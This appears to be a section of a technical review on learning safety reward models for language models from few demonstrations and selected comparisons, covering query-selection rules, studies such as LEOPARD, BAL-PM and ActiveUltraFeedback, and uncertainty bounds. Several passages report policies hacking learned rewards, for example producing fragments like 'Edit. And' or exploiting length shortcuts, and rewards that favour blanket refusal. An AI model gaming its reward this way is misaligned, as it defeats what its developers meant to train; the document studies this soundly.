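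### Uncertainty that doesn't affect behaviour

Choosing questions by information gain gives equal value to reducing any uncertainty about the weights. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so a question may reduce uncertainty without improving any decision. They propose an acquisition function (a rule for scoring possible questions) based on each question's effect on behaviour.

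The worked example supports the objection. Suppose the developer will use the reward only to choose between a bare refusal and a safe supportive reply. Before any comparison, either choice has an expected loss of 0.67 points of reward, because each has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Two possible questions are each worth 0.32 bits of information. Comparing the bare refusal with the safe supportive reply reduces the expected loss to 0.16. Comparing the leaky refusal with the plain safe answer reduces it only to 0.41, because much of the information concerns hazardous detail, which is absent from the two replies the developer is choosing between. The "best" first question, worth 0.43 bits, also reduces the loss to 0.16, so its extra information doesn't improve this decision.

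An alternative is to choose comparisons that could prevent serious mistakes. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Wilde, Kulić and Smith that searches for two plausible reward functions where the best behaviour under each scores badly under the other. The person then compares those two behaviours. Ellis and colleagues criticise the method because it has to find the optimal behaviour for any given reward function, which is hard for a robot. This is much easier for a developer choosing among 16 sampled replies, because the best reply under each candidate reward function is the one with the highest score. A related method by Lindner and colleagues is designed to gain information about the differences between policies that could each be optimal.

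Ellis and colleagues' own rule is more general. The developer supplies a function $f(r_w, r_{w'})$ that measures how well two rewards agree on what matters, and the rule picks the pair

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{w,w' \sim b(\cdot \mid Q, q)}\big[f(r_w, r_{w'})\big]\Big].$$

For each possible answer, the method computes what the updated belief would be, draws two reward functions from it and checks how well they agree. The best question is the one after which the remaining reward functions agree most, even if their weights still differ. Information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the log of the updated probability of $w$.

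They test three versions of $f$. The first checks whether each reward would predict the choices implied by the other on a list of comparisons. The second, EPIC distance, ignores differences between rewards that can't affect the optimal policy. The third uses the Boltzmann formula to turn each reward into probabilities over a fixed list of behaviours and measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The first and third need a list of cases, which the developer should take from the setting where the reward model will be used.

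In one experiment, the team learned a reward from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, and tested whether it also worked on a philosophy forum. The features included ratings of sentiment and offensiveness, several readability scores and relevance to the original post. The team simulated 50 people with different views on good writing by giving each a random set of weights, and their answers were consistent with those weights about 95 per cent of the time. The first and third versions both learned more from the same number of questions than information gain did, here and on synthetic data. All three versions did so when the team transferred a reward from one simulated robot arm to another.

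The first version beat the third on text even when both were scored by the third version's own measure of agreement, so choosing $f$ to match the goal doesn't guarantee the best result. Ellis and colleagues suspect that greedy selection partly explains this. The text experiment also differs from safety training, because people wrote the comments, no human answered the questions, and the true reward was always a weighted sum of features the learner could see.

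Choosing the cases on which the rewards must agree creates a safety risk. If a developer takes them from ordinary traffic, very few will be dangerous requests, so the rule will select few questions about how the model should respond to them. Adding rare, high-stakes prompts corrects this, but the developer has to know which ones to add. With information gain, people are at least still asked about hazardous detail when no case on the list involves it.

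All these calculations require a belief over reward functions, which is manageable when the functions have only a few weights. Reward models for language models are usually deep neural networks, and Ellis and colleagues leave the extension to such networks to future work.

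## Does this save human labels when tested?

Researchers have tested larger reward models in two lines of work that barely overlap. Some combined demonstrations with comparisons in games and simulated control tasks. Others worked with language models and chose which pairs of outputs to compare, but used no demonstrations.

Researchers measure the saving by plotting performance against the number of labels and comparing how many labels each method needs to reach the same performance. If random selection needs 3,000 labels and a selection rule needs 2,000, the rule saves a third of the labels. The percentage depends on the performance level they pick, and it usually leaves out the time experts spent on demonstrations.

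### Demonstrations and comparisons outside language models

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. Each agent began by imitating recorded human play. An annotator then compared pairs of clips of the agent's own play, each about 1.7 seconds long. A neural network learned a reward from up to 6,800 of these comparisons. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the better true score.

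Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. But they count human time in labels, which leaves out the hours people spent playing. The benefit varied a lot between games. Comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it finds a reward. In Q\*bert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without. Demonstrations made no significant difference in most of the other games, and they worsened results in Enduro, where the human expert played relatively badly.

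A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode of play, was enough for a significant improvement, and half of them worked about as well as the full set. This suggests that demonstrations helped mainly by leading the agent to parts of the game it would not have found alone. A language model can usually produce a reasonable answer without an example, so demonstrations may save fewer human labels for language models. The saving could still be large for kinds of answers that the model almost never produces.

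Some runs also used the demonstrations to train the reward model, by automatically labelling clips of human play as better than clips of the agent's play. This helped in the three games that were hardest to explore, but hurt performance in Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor. When each game's score was measured relative to the best result for that game, the lowest score with these extra labels and 3,400 ordinary ones was higher than the median score with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

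When human contractors replaced the program, results were similar in most games, but better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. One reason is that the contractors tried to encourage promising behaviour, which distorted the reward. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalised dying, which does not lower the game's score.

The trained agents did improve, since the team measured the gains by the true score. But they needed new labels throughout training. When the team trained new agents on finished reward models that were frozen, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye learned to exploit the models' errors and scored much worse. A developer with a fixed number of expert hours would therefore have to keep some for later in training.

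The team chose clips at random, so none of the saving came from careful selection of questions. They did this because an earlier method, which looked for disagreement among several reward models, had done no better than random choice and had slowed training.

Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) did select their questions in *MORAL*, and their method is close to the four-step procedure. It learns one reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then uses comparisons to decide how much weight each function gets. The method needs so few comparisons partly because they only have to determine two or three weights.

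In one test, an agent in a small grid could rescue six people or stay by a fire extinguisher. The researchers hand-wrote a reward for using the extinguisher. They used 50 demonstrations by a simulated expert to learn a reward for rescuing people, and 25 comparisons selected by volume removal to set the balance between the two rewards. The agent rescued 5.8 people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 time steps at the extinguisher. An agent that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons rescued 5.6 people but spent 12 steps at the extinguisher.

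The second agent had neither the demonstrations nor the handwritten reward, and the researchers gave it more comparisons to make up for this, so the 40-fold difference in labels doesn't show how many labels good questions save. A fairer test, in a larger grid, changed only the questions. With selected questions, the agent's behaviour came closer to the requested balance of goals as the number of answers grew, whereas with random questions, 50 answers gave a worse match than 25. Selected questions still did slightly better than random ones when 30 per cent of the answers were random. Peschl and colleagues don't calculate what percentage of labels this saves, and all the answers came from a program rather than people.

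They also tried to corrupt the agent. Two simulated experts had different goals, but both avoided breaking vases. The researchers then gave 25 comparisons that always favoured the behaviour that broke more vases, and the agent still broke fewer as training went on. The comparisons could only shift weight between two reward functions that both penalised broken vases. A safety team might welcome this protection against careless reviewers, but the same restriction would prevent good reviewers from correcting a mistake that all the demonstrators share.

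*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) tested whether a mixture of feedback is better than one kind alone. Its method, LEOPARD, trains a reward model on demonstrations and comparisons together. Training raises the probability that a Boltzmann chooser would pick each demonstration over the agent's own attempts. Programs supplied all the feedback for four simulated control tasks. LEOPARD did better on all four than the common approach of learning a reward from demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, LEOPARD scored 5,650 and the common approach scored 1,540.

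The researchers first found how many comparisons LEOPARD needed to do moderately well using comparisons alone, and how many demonstrations it needed using demonstrations alone. The mixture used half of each amount. The table gives the average final score over 16 runs, excluding a few Cliff Walking runs that the researchers treated as outliers. Higher scores are better.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
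|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |

The mixture had a higher average than comparisons alone on every task, but it beat demonstrations alone on only two of the four. Every difference between the mixture and demonstrations alone is less than twice its standard error, so the experiment doesn't settle which is better. The budgets also may not have required equal human effort, because nobody measured how long a person would take to provide each kind of feedback. LEOPARD picks its comparisons at random, so it provides no evidence about query selection.

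### Choosing output pairs for language models

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested their method, BAL-PM, on existing human judgements. The pool held about 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and BAL-PM saw each label only after selecting the pair. The team measured how much probability the reward model assigned to people's choices in new comparisons. To match random selection, BAL-PM needed 33 per cent fewer labels when tested on Reddit posts and 68 per cent fewer when tested on news articles, which the training pool didn't contain.

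On the Reddit test, choosing the pairs with the highest estimated information gain was no better than choosing at random. Melo and colleagues estimated the gain from the disagreement among several small networks that all took the internal state of one frozen language model as input. BAL-PM adds to this estimate a bonus for prompts unlike those already in the training set. Its saving on Reddit stayed at 31 to 33 per cent when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. They did not train a policy with the resulting reward models, so they showed an improvement only in predicting human choices.

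Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a different idea. A reward model that only has to say which response is better doesn't need to know by how much. For each pair, they estimate the difference in reward, $\hat\Delta$, and a margin of error, $D$, and ask about the pair with the largest value of

$$D - |\hat\Delta|.$$

Suppose the estimated difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.6 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the better response is already clear and the pair's value is −0.5. The second range includes zero and that pair's value is 0.4, so the method selects it for labeling. Two identical responses have a difference of exactly zero with no margin of error, so this rule avoids the flaw in volume removal.

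In theory, the saving in labels can be very large. In an example with 100 unrelated questions, 99 have clear answers and one is close, with a tenth of the reward difference. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly keeps collecting labels for all 100 until the close one is settled, which takes on the order of 10,000 labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops collecting labels for the clear questions early and needs on the order of 200, if we ignore constants and logarithms. Real output pairs share features, so a label for one pair also helps with others, and the advantage should be smaller.

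They tested the rule on human judgements in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with a linear reward model on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model. The program requested labels in batches of 50, and the team averaged the results over 50 runs. Throughout, the reward model predicted held-out judgements more accurately when the rule chose which examples to label than when they were chosen at random or by four other methods. The team reports accuracy curves but not the percentage of labels saved.

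Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models, acting as judges, gave higher average scores to the responses picked with the new rule than to those from any of the five alternatives, though some of the confidence intervals for the differences included zero. The same policy wrote all the responses, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model would improve a policy trained with it.

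*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote a response, and a selection rule picked two of the responses to compare. A language model scored each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The team then used the pairs to train a policy by direct preference optimization and, separately, a reward model.

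The table shows the gains over the starting model from the full set of about 60,000 pairs. The policy gain is an average over tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The reward model gain is on RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench. The team treats policy differences below 0.008 and reward model differences below 0.02 as noise.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy | Reward model |
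|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large Qwen model against a small one, no judge (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of the rules based on a gap in quality did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs, a saving of at least 83 per cent. The reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset, a saving of only about a third.

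The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants a safety reward model. The policy didn't learn from the reward model, so the large saving doesn't show that a reward model built from fewer labels would train a better policy. DeltaQwen shows how much policy quality and reward model quality can differ. It uses no labels and assumes that the larger model's answer is always better, yet it produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model.

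The savings in this study are in a language model's judgements, because no person labelled anything. Melikidze and colleagues list both an interface for human annotators and datasets on expert subjects as future work.

Their results are also in tension with Zhao and Jun's rule, which favours close calls. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a clear gap in quality gives a less noisy training signal than a choice between two strong answers. But the studies used different data, judges and measures of success, and neither tested the other's rule, so a developer can't yet tell which would suit safety comparisons.

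### Why the gains may be small

Labellers typically agree on which response is better 60 to 75 per cent of the time, according to Melo and colleagues. If two labellers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 75 per cent agreement means that each is right about 85 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent agreement means about 72 per cent. At those accuracies, one label provides at most 0.40 and 0.15 bits of information respectively, however well the developer chose the pair. A selection rule can also fail to distinguish human disagreement from something the reward model has yet to learn, and so keep selecting pairs on which people will never agree.

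Selecting prompts in batches can also waste labels, when the same prompt appears more than once in a batch. In the Reddit experiment, only about 70 per cent of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct when the program used information gain alone. Random choice gave more varied batches. BAL-PM avoided repeats within a batch until it had used nearly all of the roughly 14,000 distinct prompts in the pool.

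All of these rules depend on estimating the reward model's uncertainty, which large networks do badly. An ensemble of small networks on one frozen language model takes little compute, but its members all use the same representation of the text. If the frozen model represents a safe reply and a subtly dangerous one almost identically, every member will give them about the same score, and the members' agreement will look like certainty. Melo and colleagues say that an earlier study by Gleave and Irving, which trained every network in the ensemble in full, also found no benefit over random choice.

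Finally, random choice is hard to beat when the test cases resemble the pool, because it covers common kinds of prompt in the right proportions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports a reward model gain of 0.278 from random pairs, compared with a best result of 0.339, and concludes that variety matters more for reward models than large gaps in quality.

Selection saved more labels on news articles than on Reddit posts, which suggests that it helps more when the reward model will face unfamiliar cases, as a safety reward model often will. But that test had only 2,284 comparisons, all about summaries. Random choice from ordinary traffic would also be too easy a baseline for safety, because few messages are dangerous. A sensible developer would filter for risky prompts first, so a selection rule should beat random choice from the filtered pool.

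### The missing test

No published study appears to run the whole procedure on a language model, from a few safety demonstrations through query selection to a finished safety reward model. Brown and colleagues say LEOPARD could be used to fine-tune language models, but leave this to future work. The language model studies start without demonstrations and contain little about safety.

An experiment that filled this gap would give every method the same number of expert hours, including time spent reading as well as writing. If a demonstration took 20 minutes and a comparison took four, 20 hours would cover 60 demonstrations, 300 comparisons, or 30 demonstrations and 150 comparisons. These times are invented, and a pilot would have to measure the real ones, because the result could depend heavily on their ratio.

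Each condition that includes comparisons should have one version with random pairs and one with selected pairs. Otherwise, a good result from combining demonstrations and comparisons could be due to the demonstrations, the choice of pairs or both. That makes five conditions, all with the same starting model and pool of prompts. Scoring the reward models after 5, 10 and 20 hours would show how many hours a method saves. Repeating the experiment with different experts would show whether the result depends on who wrote the demonstrations.

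Another useful baseline would be a language model that rates responses for safety with no reward training. In the PARED experiments, a plain average of another model's ratings did about as well as learned weights in some runs. A method that uses 20 hours of expert time ought to do better than such an average.

Experts who took no part in the training should judge pairs of responses to held-out prompts. The researchers should report accuracy separately for harmful and harmless prompts, because a reward model that always favours refusal could do very well on the harmful prompts and badly on the rest. They should then train a policy with each reward model and have experts compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote each one.

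The test set may take more expert time than any other part. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent, a study needs about 1,100 pairs if each reward model has its own sample. At four minutes a pair, that is 73 hours of expert time for the harmful prompts and another 73 for the harmless ones. Scoring all the reward models on the same pairs would allow a smaller test set, and later studies could reuse it.

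## What goes wrong when there are too few demonstrations?

A reward model can fit every demonstration and still be wrong, because many reward functions fit the same demonstrations equally well. The fitting procedure may select one based on factors that have little to do with safety. Training then pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring responses, whose scores are often the most inflated.

### How the fit picks one reward function

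In the worked example, three candidates tied after the three demonstrations only because all candidates started with equal probabilities. If "refuse" had started out twice as likely as each of the others, it would have finished at 0.5, with "avoid hazard" and "support" at about 0.25 each. More demonstrations of the same kind would not change that ratio, so the prior alone determines which candidate leads.

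When a neural network supplies the features, the result also depends on which differences the network represents most strongly. Suppose the developer fits a linear reward with a bell-curve prior centred on zero, and the expert's answer differs from the alternative in the same way in every pair. The best-fitting weights are then proportional to that difference. In an invented case, a refusal changes one feature by 1 because it uses stock phrases, while hazardous detail changes another feature by only 0.2 because it depends on a few technical words. Refusal gets five times the weight. Since the score multiplies each weight by its feature, refusal has 25 times the influence. With weights of 1 and −0.2, the scores are:

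| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 1.00 |
| Refusal that leaks hazardous detail | 0.96 |
| Safe answer | 0 |
| Hazardous answer | −0.04 |

A policy trained on these scores would learn to refuse everything, and would gain almost nothing from leaving out the hazardous detail.

Small samples also produce coincidences. A linear reward on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, has 2,048 features. If an irrelevant feature is equally likely to be higher in the expert's answer or in the alternative, the chance that it is higher on the same side in all 10 pairs is 1 in 512. Among 2,048 independent features, about four would perfectly separate the expert's answers from the alternatives by chance. With 20 pairs, the expected number drops to 0.004. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore remove coincidences, but not ties like the one between "refuse" and "support".

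Optimisation makes these errors matter more. Suppose the true quality of a model's responses and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one. The best-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.5 and an average true quality of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Quality still rises in this mild case, but the gap between score and quality widens as more responses are sampled. If the reward model greatly overrates a rare kind of response, a large sample will probably include one, and quality can fall. Reinforcement learning is riskier than picking from 16 samples because it can make such a rare response the policy's usual one.

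### The Alignment Auditor experiment

*The Alignment Auditor* shows this happening to a language model. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train a copy of a baseline model to produce text that an automated classifier rated as less toxic. The trained copy served as the expert, and the negative of the classifier's toxicity score served as the true reward. Both models then generated about 20 tokens after each of the same prompts, which came from a public collection for testing toxicity.

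The researchers labelled the expert's continuation as the better one in each pair and inferred a reward from the pairs. The reward was a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's internal states. They represented the belief about each weight as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. They split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the belief after each round as the prior for the next. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs in a round, but the fitting program processed them in batches of 256, so even the first round probably contained hundreds.

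To test the result, the researchers trained the baseline model on the mean weights from each round. The policy trained on the first round's weights hacked the reward. Its continuations went off topic, repeated themselves or stopped abruptly, and one read, in full, "Edit. And". These continuations contained few toxic words, but training was unstable and the policy's measured toxicity was higher than in later rounds. From the second round on, the continuations were fluent and mostly on topic. The training curves closely followed those of a policy trained on the classifier itself, and toxicity fell about as much.

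This is good evidence that too little data can lead to reward hacking and that more data of the same kind can stop it. But each round also added 3,000 steps of fitting, so longer fitting may explain part of the improvement. The expert was also an unusually easy test case, because it differed from the baseline only through training on a single automated score, whereas a clinician's answers differ from a model's in many ways at once. The researchers repeated the analysis for helpfulness, again treating an automated score as the truth.

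### Can the reward model detect its own ignorance?

The researchers suggest monitoring the remaining uncertainty about the weights, measured by the log-determinant of the covariance, which here is the sum of the logs of the variances. This measure fell in every round for Llama-3.2-1B, which they take as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. They suggest that a rise would point to conflicting data or a badly specified reward.

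In this model, however, the measure has to fall. Let $s_j^2$ be the variance of weight $j$ before a round and $\sigma_j^2$ its variance afterwards. Setting the slope of the fitting objective to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \frac{1}{s_j^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,(\Delta\phi_{ij})^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the expert's continuation is the better one in pair $i$, and $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ is the difference between the two continuations in feature $j$. Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so a completed fit can never increase a variance, even if the data conflict.

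The variances would shrink even if the labels were wrong. Swapping every label, so that the toxic continuation counted as better in each pair, would reverse the sign of the mean weights but leave the variances unchanged. In one set of the paper's results, the log-determinant fell from −196 to −897 while pairwise prediction accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent. Accuracy did improve over the rounds in the main Llama experiment, which is better evidence than the shrinking variances because accuracy could have failed to improve.

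The researchers also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. They conclude that the reward model reliably flags unfamiliar inputs. Their distance measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how much the features vary and how they are correlated. For a linear reward with separate variances, the uncertainty about a text's score is

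$$\mathrm{Var}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \phi_j(x,y)^2.$$

The researchers standardised the features, so a typical training text lies near zero and an unusual one lies far from it. If the features were also uncorrelated and the weights equally uncertain, this variance would be an exact multiple of the squared distance from zero. That would be true even before training, because the prior gives every weight the same variance. The high correlation is therefore mostly a consequence of the design, and an untrained reward model could produce a similar one.

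The variance can still help a developer find unusual texts, though plain distance from the training data would work about as well. Neither will reveal an error on a text close to that data, such as a high score for a subtly dangerous reply whose features nearly match those of a safe one.

In another test, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts and found that the reward model's uncertainty rose. A keyword new to the reward model would have this effect simply by moving the text away from the training data. Shortcuts that the reward model has already learned are more dangerous, because they make it confident. For example, if the expert thanks the user in nearly every demonstration, a reply that thanks the user will be familiar and will not raise the uncertainty.

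### Results with very few examples

The evidence on learning from few examples mostly concerns expert judgements rather than demonstrations. A judgement example contains a prompt, a response and a verdict on that response, sometimes with reasons. Like a comparison, it can show what a bad response looks like, which a demonstration doesn't. A method that learns well from 100 judgements might therefore learn poorly from 100 demonstrations.

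*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes how to build a reward model from up to 130 judgements without changing any of the network's weights. The researchers run the examples through a language model and record the average output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. They then search for the heads that matter most for the judgement. To score a new response, they insert the stored averages at those heads, ask the model whether the response meets the standard, and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

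The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the safety part of RewardBench for two models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Method | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, no examples | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 58.7 | 80.0 |
| Activation reward model | 71.0 | 78.0 |

The new method improved safety accuracy by only about two points over asking the model directly, so the models already had most of their ability to judge safety before seeing any examples. Putting eight examples in the prompt made one model much worse but improved the other more than the new method did. These uneven results make it hard for a developer to predict how a handful of examples will affect a particular model.

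The same researchers built PreferenceHack, a benchmark for known shortcuts. In its text portion, another language model rewrote wrong answers to be longer, more structured or more positive. A reward model gets 80 examples of one shortcut and is then tested on whether it scores the correct answer higher in 920 new pairs. They report that their method beats GPT-4o on this benchmark. This suggests that a few dozen judgements can correct a shortcut the developer already knows about, such as the preference for length that a policy exploited in the PARED experiments. But the pairs are fixed, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a policy searches for a shortcut that nobody has listed.

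In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained policies against rewards built from a few examples. A strong language model from Anthropic served as the expert, and weaker models learned to write short stories or plans for alignment research experiments. The reward model, a copy of the weaker model, graded the policy's work. Ye and Benton measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores.

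Putting five of the expert's grading examples in the reward model's prompt was largely ineffective. With some of these prompts, the reward model's grades agreed well with the expert's at first, but the policy soon learned to raise its score without improving by the expert's standard. This happened faster than with a rubric, a set of grading rules that the strong model wrote from 10 graded examples. In the story task, rubrics achieved up to 35 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 8 per cent when the weaker model graded without help. In the research task, rubrics achieved about 35 per cent, but grading without help achieved 39 per cent.

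Examples specific to each prompt did better on stories. With two graded examples for each topic, the policy achieved around 35 per cent of the possible improvement, though this took about 5,000 expert grades in total. The same approach gave no improvement on the research task. Fine-tuning the reward model on thousands of the expert's written assessments worked reliably. When Ye and Benton kept only the numerical scores, the policy began to exploit the reward model within 200 steps of each update, so the written reasons were important.

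The study's expert was a language model and neither task concerned safety, so the exact percentages may not carry over to clinicians. The study still gives developers reason to doubt that high agreement with the expert on fresh responses means the few examples were enough. Training sometimes made the policy worse by the expert's standard even when the reward and the expert's scores were positively correlated. Measuring that correlation cleanly also took on the order of 1,000 expert grades, far more than the number of examples in the prompt.

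### Are there enough demonstrations?

Another check is to ask how badly the policy could perform under the reward functions that remain plausible. Brown and Niekum developed a way to calculate this for robots. In Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the central quantity is the policy loss, meaning the reward that a policy gives up compared with the best possible policy. For one-step answers, the loss under a set of weights $w$ is

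$$L(\pi, w) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{y} r_w(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_w(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

The procedure draws many reward functions from the posterior, computes the policy's loss under each and sorts the losses. The loss at the 95th percentile is the 95 per cent value-at-risk, so the posterior gives at least a 95 per cent probability that the true loss is no larger. Because the draws are only a sample, Brown and Niekum choose a slightly higher loss from the list. With 1,000 draws, they would report the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, which gives 95 per cent confidence that random sampling hasn't made the figure too low.

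This calculation is easier for a language model developer than for a roboticist, because finding the best of 16 sampled replies takes no planning.

Suppose the model in the worked example can give only a bare refusal or a safe supportive reply, and the policy picks the refusal. After three demonstrations, there is a one-in-three chance that "support" is right, in which case the policy loses 2 points, so the 95 per cent value-at-risk is 2. If the reviewer prefers the bare refusal and then the plain answer in the two comparisons described earlier, the chance of that loss falls to 6.3 per cent. The policy then passes at the 90 per cent level but still fails at 95.

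If the model can also offer a supportive refusal, all three remaining candidates give it at least as high a reward as any other reply. The value-at-risk is then zero, although the developer still doesn't know which candidate is correct. Demonstrations can therefore be enough to make a decision without identifying the reward. But the value-at-risk accounts only for uncertainty that the posterior represents. It would also be zero for a policy that gave this supportive refusal to a harmless question, because none of the four candidates penalises refusal.

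Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) turn the bound into a stopping rule in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner requests demonstrations until the bound falls below a threshold the user has chosen. Raw reward units are hard to interpret, so the rule uses the policy's loss divided by the loss of a policy that acts at random. A result of 0 means perfect performance and 1 means no better than chance. In another version, the learner stops once the new policy beats an existing one by a chosen margin, which suits a developer who wants to replace a language model already in use.

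On a small simulated grid with four features, the bound came close to zero within five or six demonstrations, and it was at least as large as the true loss in almost every trial. A program generated these demonstrations by picking random starting points and supplying the best action for each. The prompts an expert happens to have answered are unlikely to be as varied, and the answers are unlikely to be as free of mistakes. Trinh and colleagues also report that people in a user study reached the performance they wanted without needing to give perfect demonstrations.

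They compare their rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for several consecutive demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy predicts held-out demonstrations. Near-identical demonstrations would satisfy both simpler rules. In the worked example, a fourth and fifth supportive refusal would leave the policy unchanged and match its predictions, but the three candidates would stay tied. The value-at-risk for choosing between a bare refusal and support would stay at 2, so a learner using the stopping rule based on it would correctly request more demonstrations.

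The bound averages over prompts, so a policy can satisfy it while failing on rare, dangerous ones. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a policy did no better than chance on those messages and handled all others perfectly, its normalised loss would be only about 0.0005, assuming the same range of rewards for every message. Developers should therefore calculate a separate bound for each kind of dangerous request.

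### When only a few features matter

The number of demonstrations needed depends on how many features could affect the reward. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study this for comparisons. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the best achievable error in a linear reward shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. If only $k$ of the weights differ from zero, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to

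$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n},$$

even though the developer doesn't know in advance which $k$ features matter. If 20 of 2,048 features matter, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 93, so the same accuracy would take roughly a twenty-second as many comparisons, ignoring constants.

Searching every possible set of 20 features would take far too long. Yao and colleagues instead add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero and does almost as well in theory. They tested it on public preference data with a linear reward on top of a frozen Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy rose by at least 3 per cent, and with 800 comparisons the fitted reward used about 4.5 per cent of the features. When they trained the whole network, the improvement was only 0.9 per cent.

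These results are for comparisons, but they also apply to demonstrations if the developer pairs each one with an alternative and uses the same likelihood. The larger problem is that the basic guarantee covers only the reward differences in the pairs already collected. Predicting the differences in new pairs requires a further condition, which fails if two features always change together. For example, when every demonstration both refuses and offers support, the penalty is the same whether the weight is all on one feature or split between them. If the network represents refusal slightly more strongly, the penalty is lowest when all the weight is on refusal.

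For the same reason, a small set of named features, like the eight in PARED, requires less data. This approach relies on the developer's judgement, rather than the penalty, to decide which features matter.

### Averaging, pessimism and more queries

A developer who can't get more demonstrations can average each response's score over the posterior instead of relying on a single guess at the reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this gives the lowest expected loss. But with a linear reward, the average is another linear reward with the mean weights, and a policy can exploit its errors like those of any other reward model. Averaging didn't prevent the failure in *The Alignment Auditor*, where the policy that produced fragments was trained on posterior mean weights.

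Pessimistic scoring uses the uncertainty that averaging discards. The developer scores each response by a low estimate of its reward, such as the fifth percentile over the posterior, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Demonstrations and comparisons reveal only differences between responses to the same prompt, so it makes sense to measure the uncertainty relative to a reference reply:

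$$r_{\text{low}}(x,y) = \bar w\cdot\Delta\phi - \kappa\sqrt{\Delta\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\Delta\phi}.$$

Here $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features between the response and the reference, $\bar w$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the weights, and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. The table compares the average and lowest scores across the three surviving candidates in the worked example. The reference is a plain, safe answer.

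| Reply | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive refusal | 1.33 | 0 |
| Safe support without refusal | 0.67 | 0 |
| Supportive refusal that leaks hazardous detail | 0.67 | −2 |
| Support with hazardous detail | 0 | −2 |
| Plain safe answer | 0 | 0 |

The leaky refusal has about the same average score as safe support. The lowest score separates them clearly, but it is the same for every safe reply, so it can't be used to pick the most helpful one. Caution can also increase over-refusal. If all the demonstrations are refusals, a plain answer to a harmless question is less familiar than a refusal, and a penalty for unfamiliarity will lower the answer's score.

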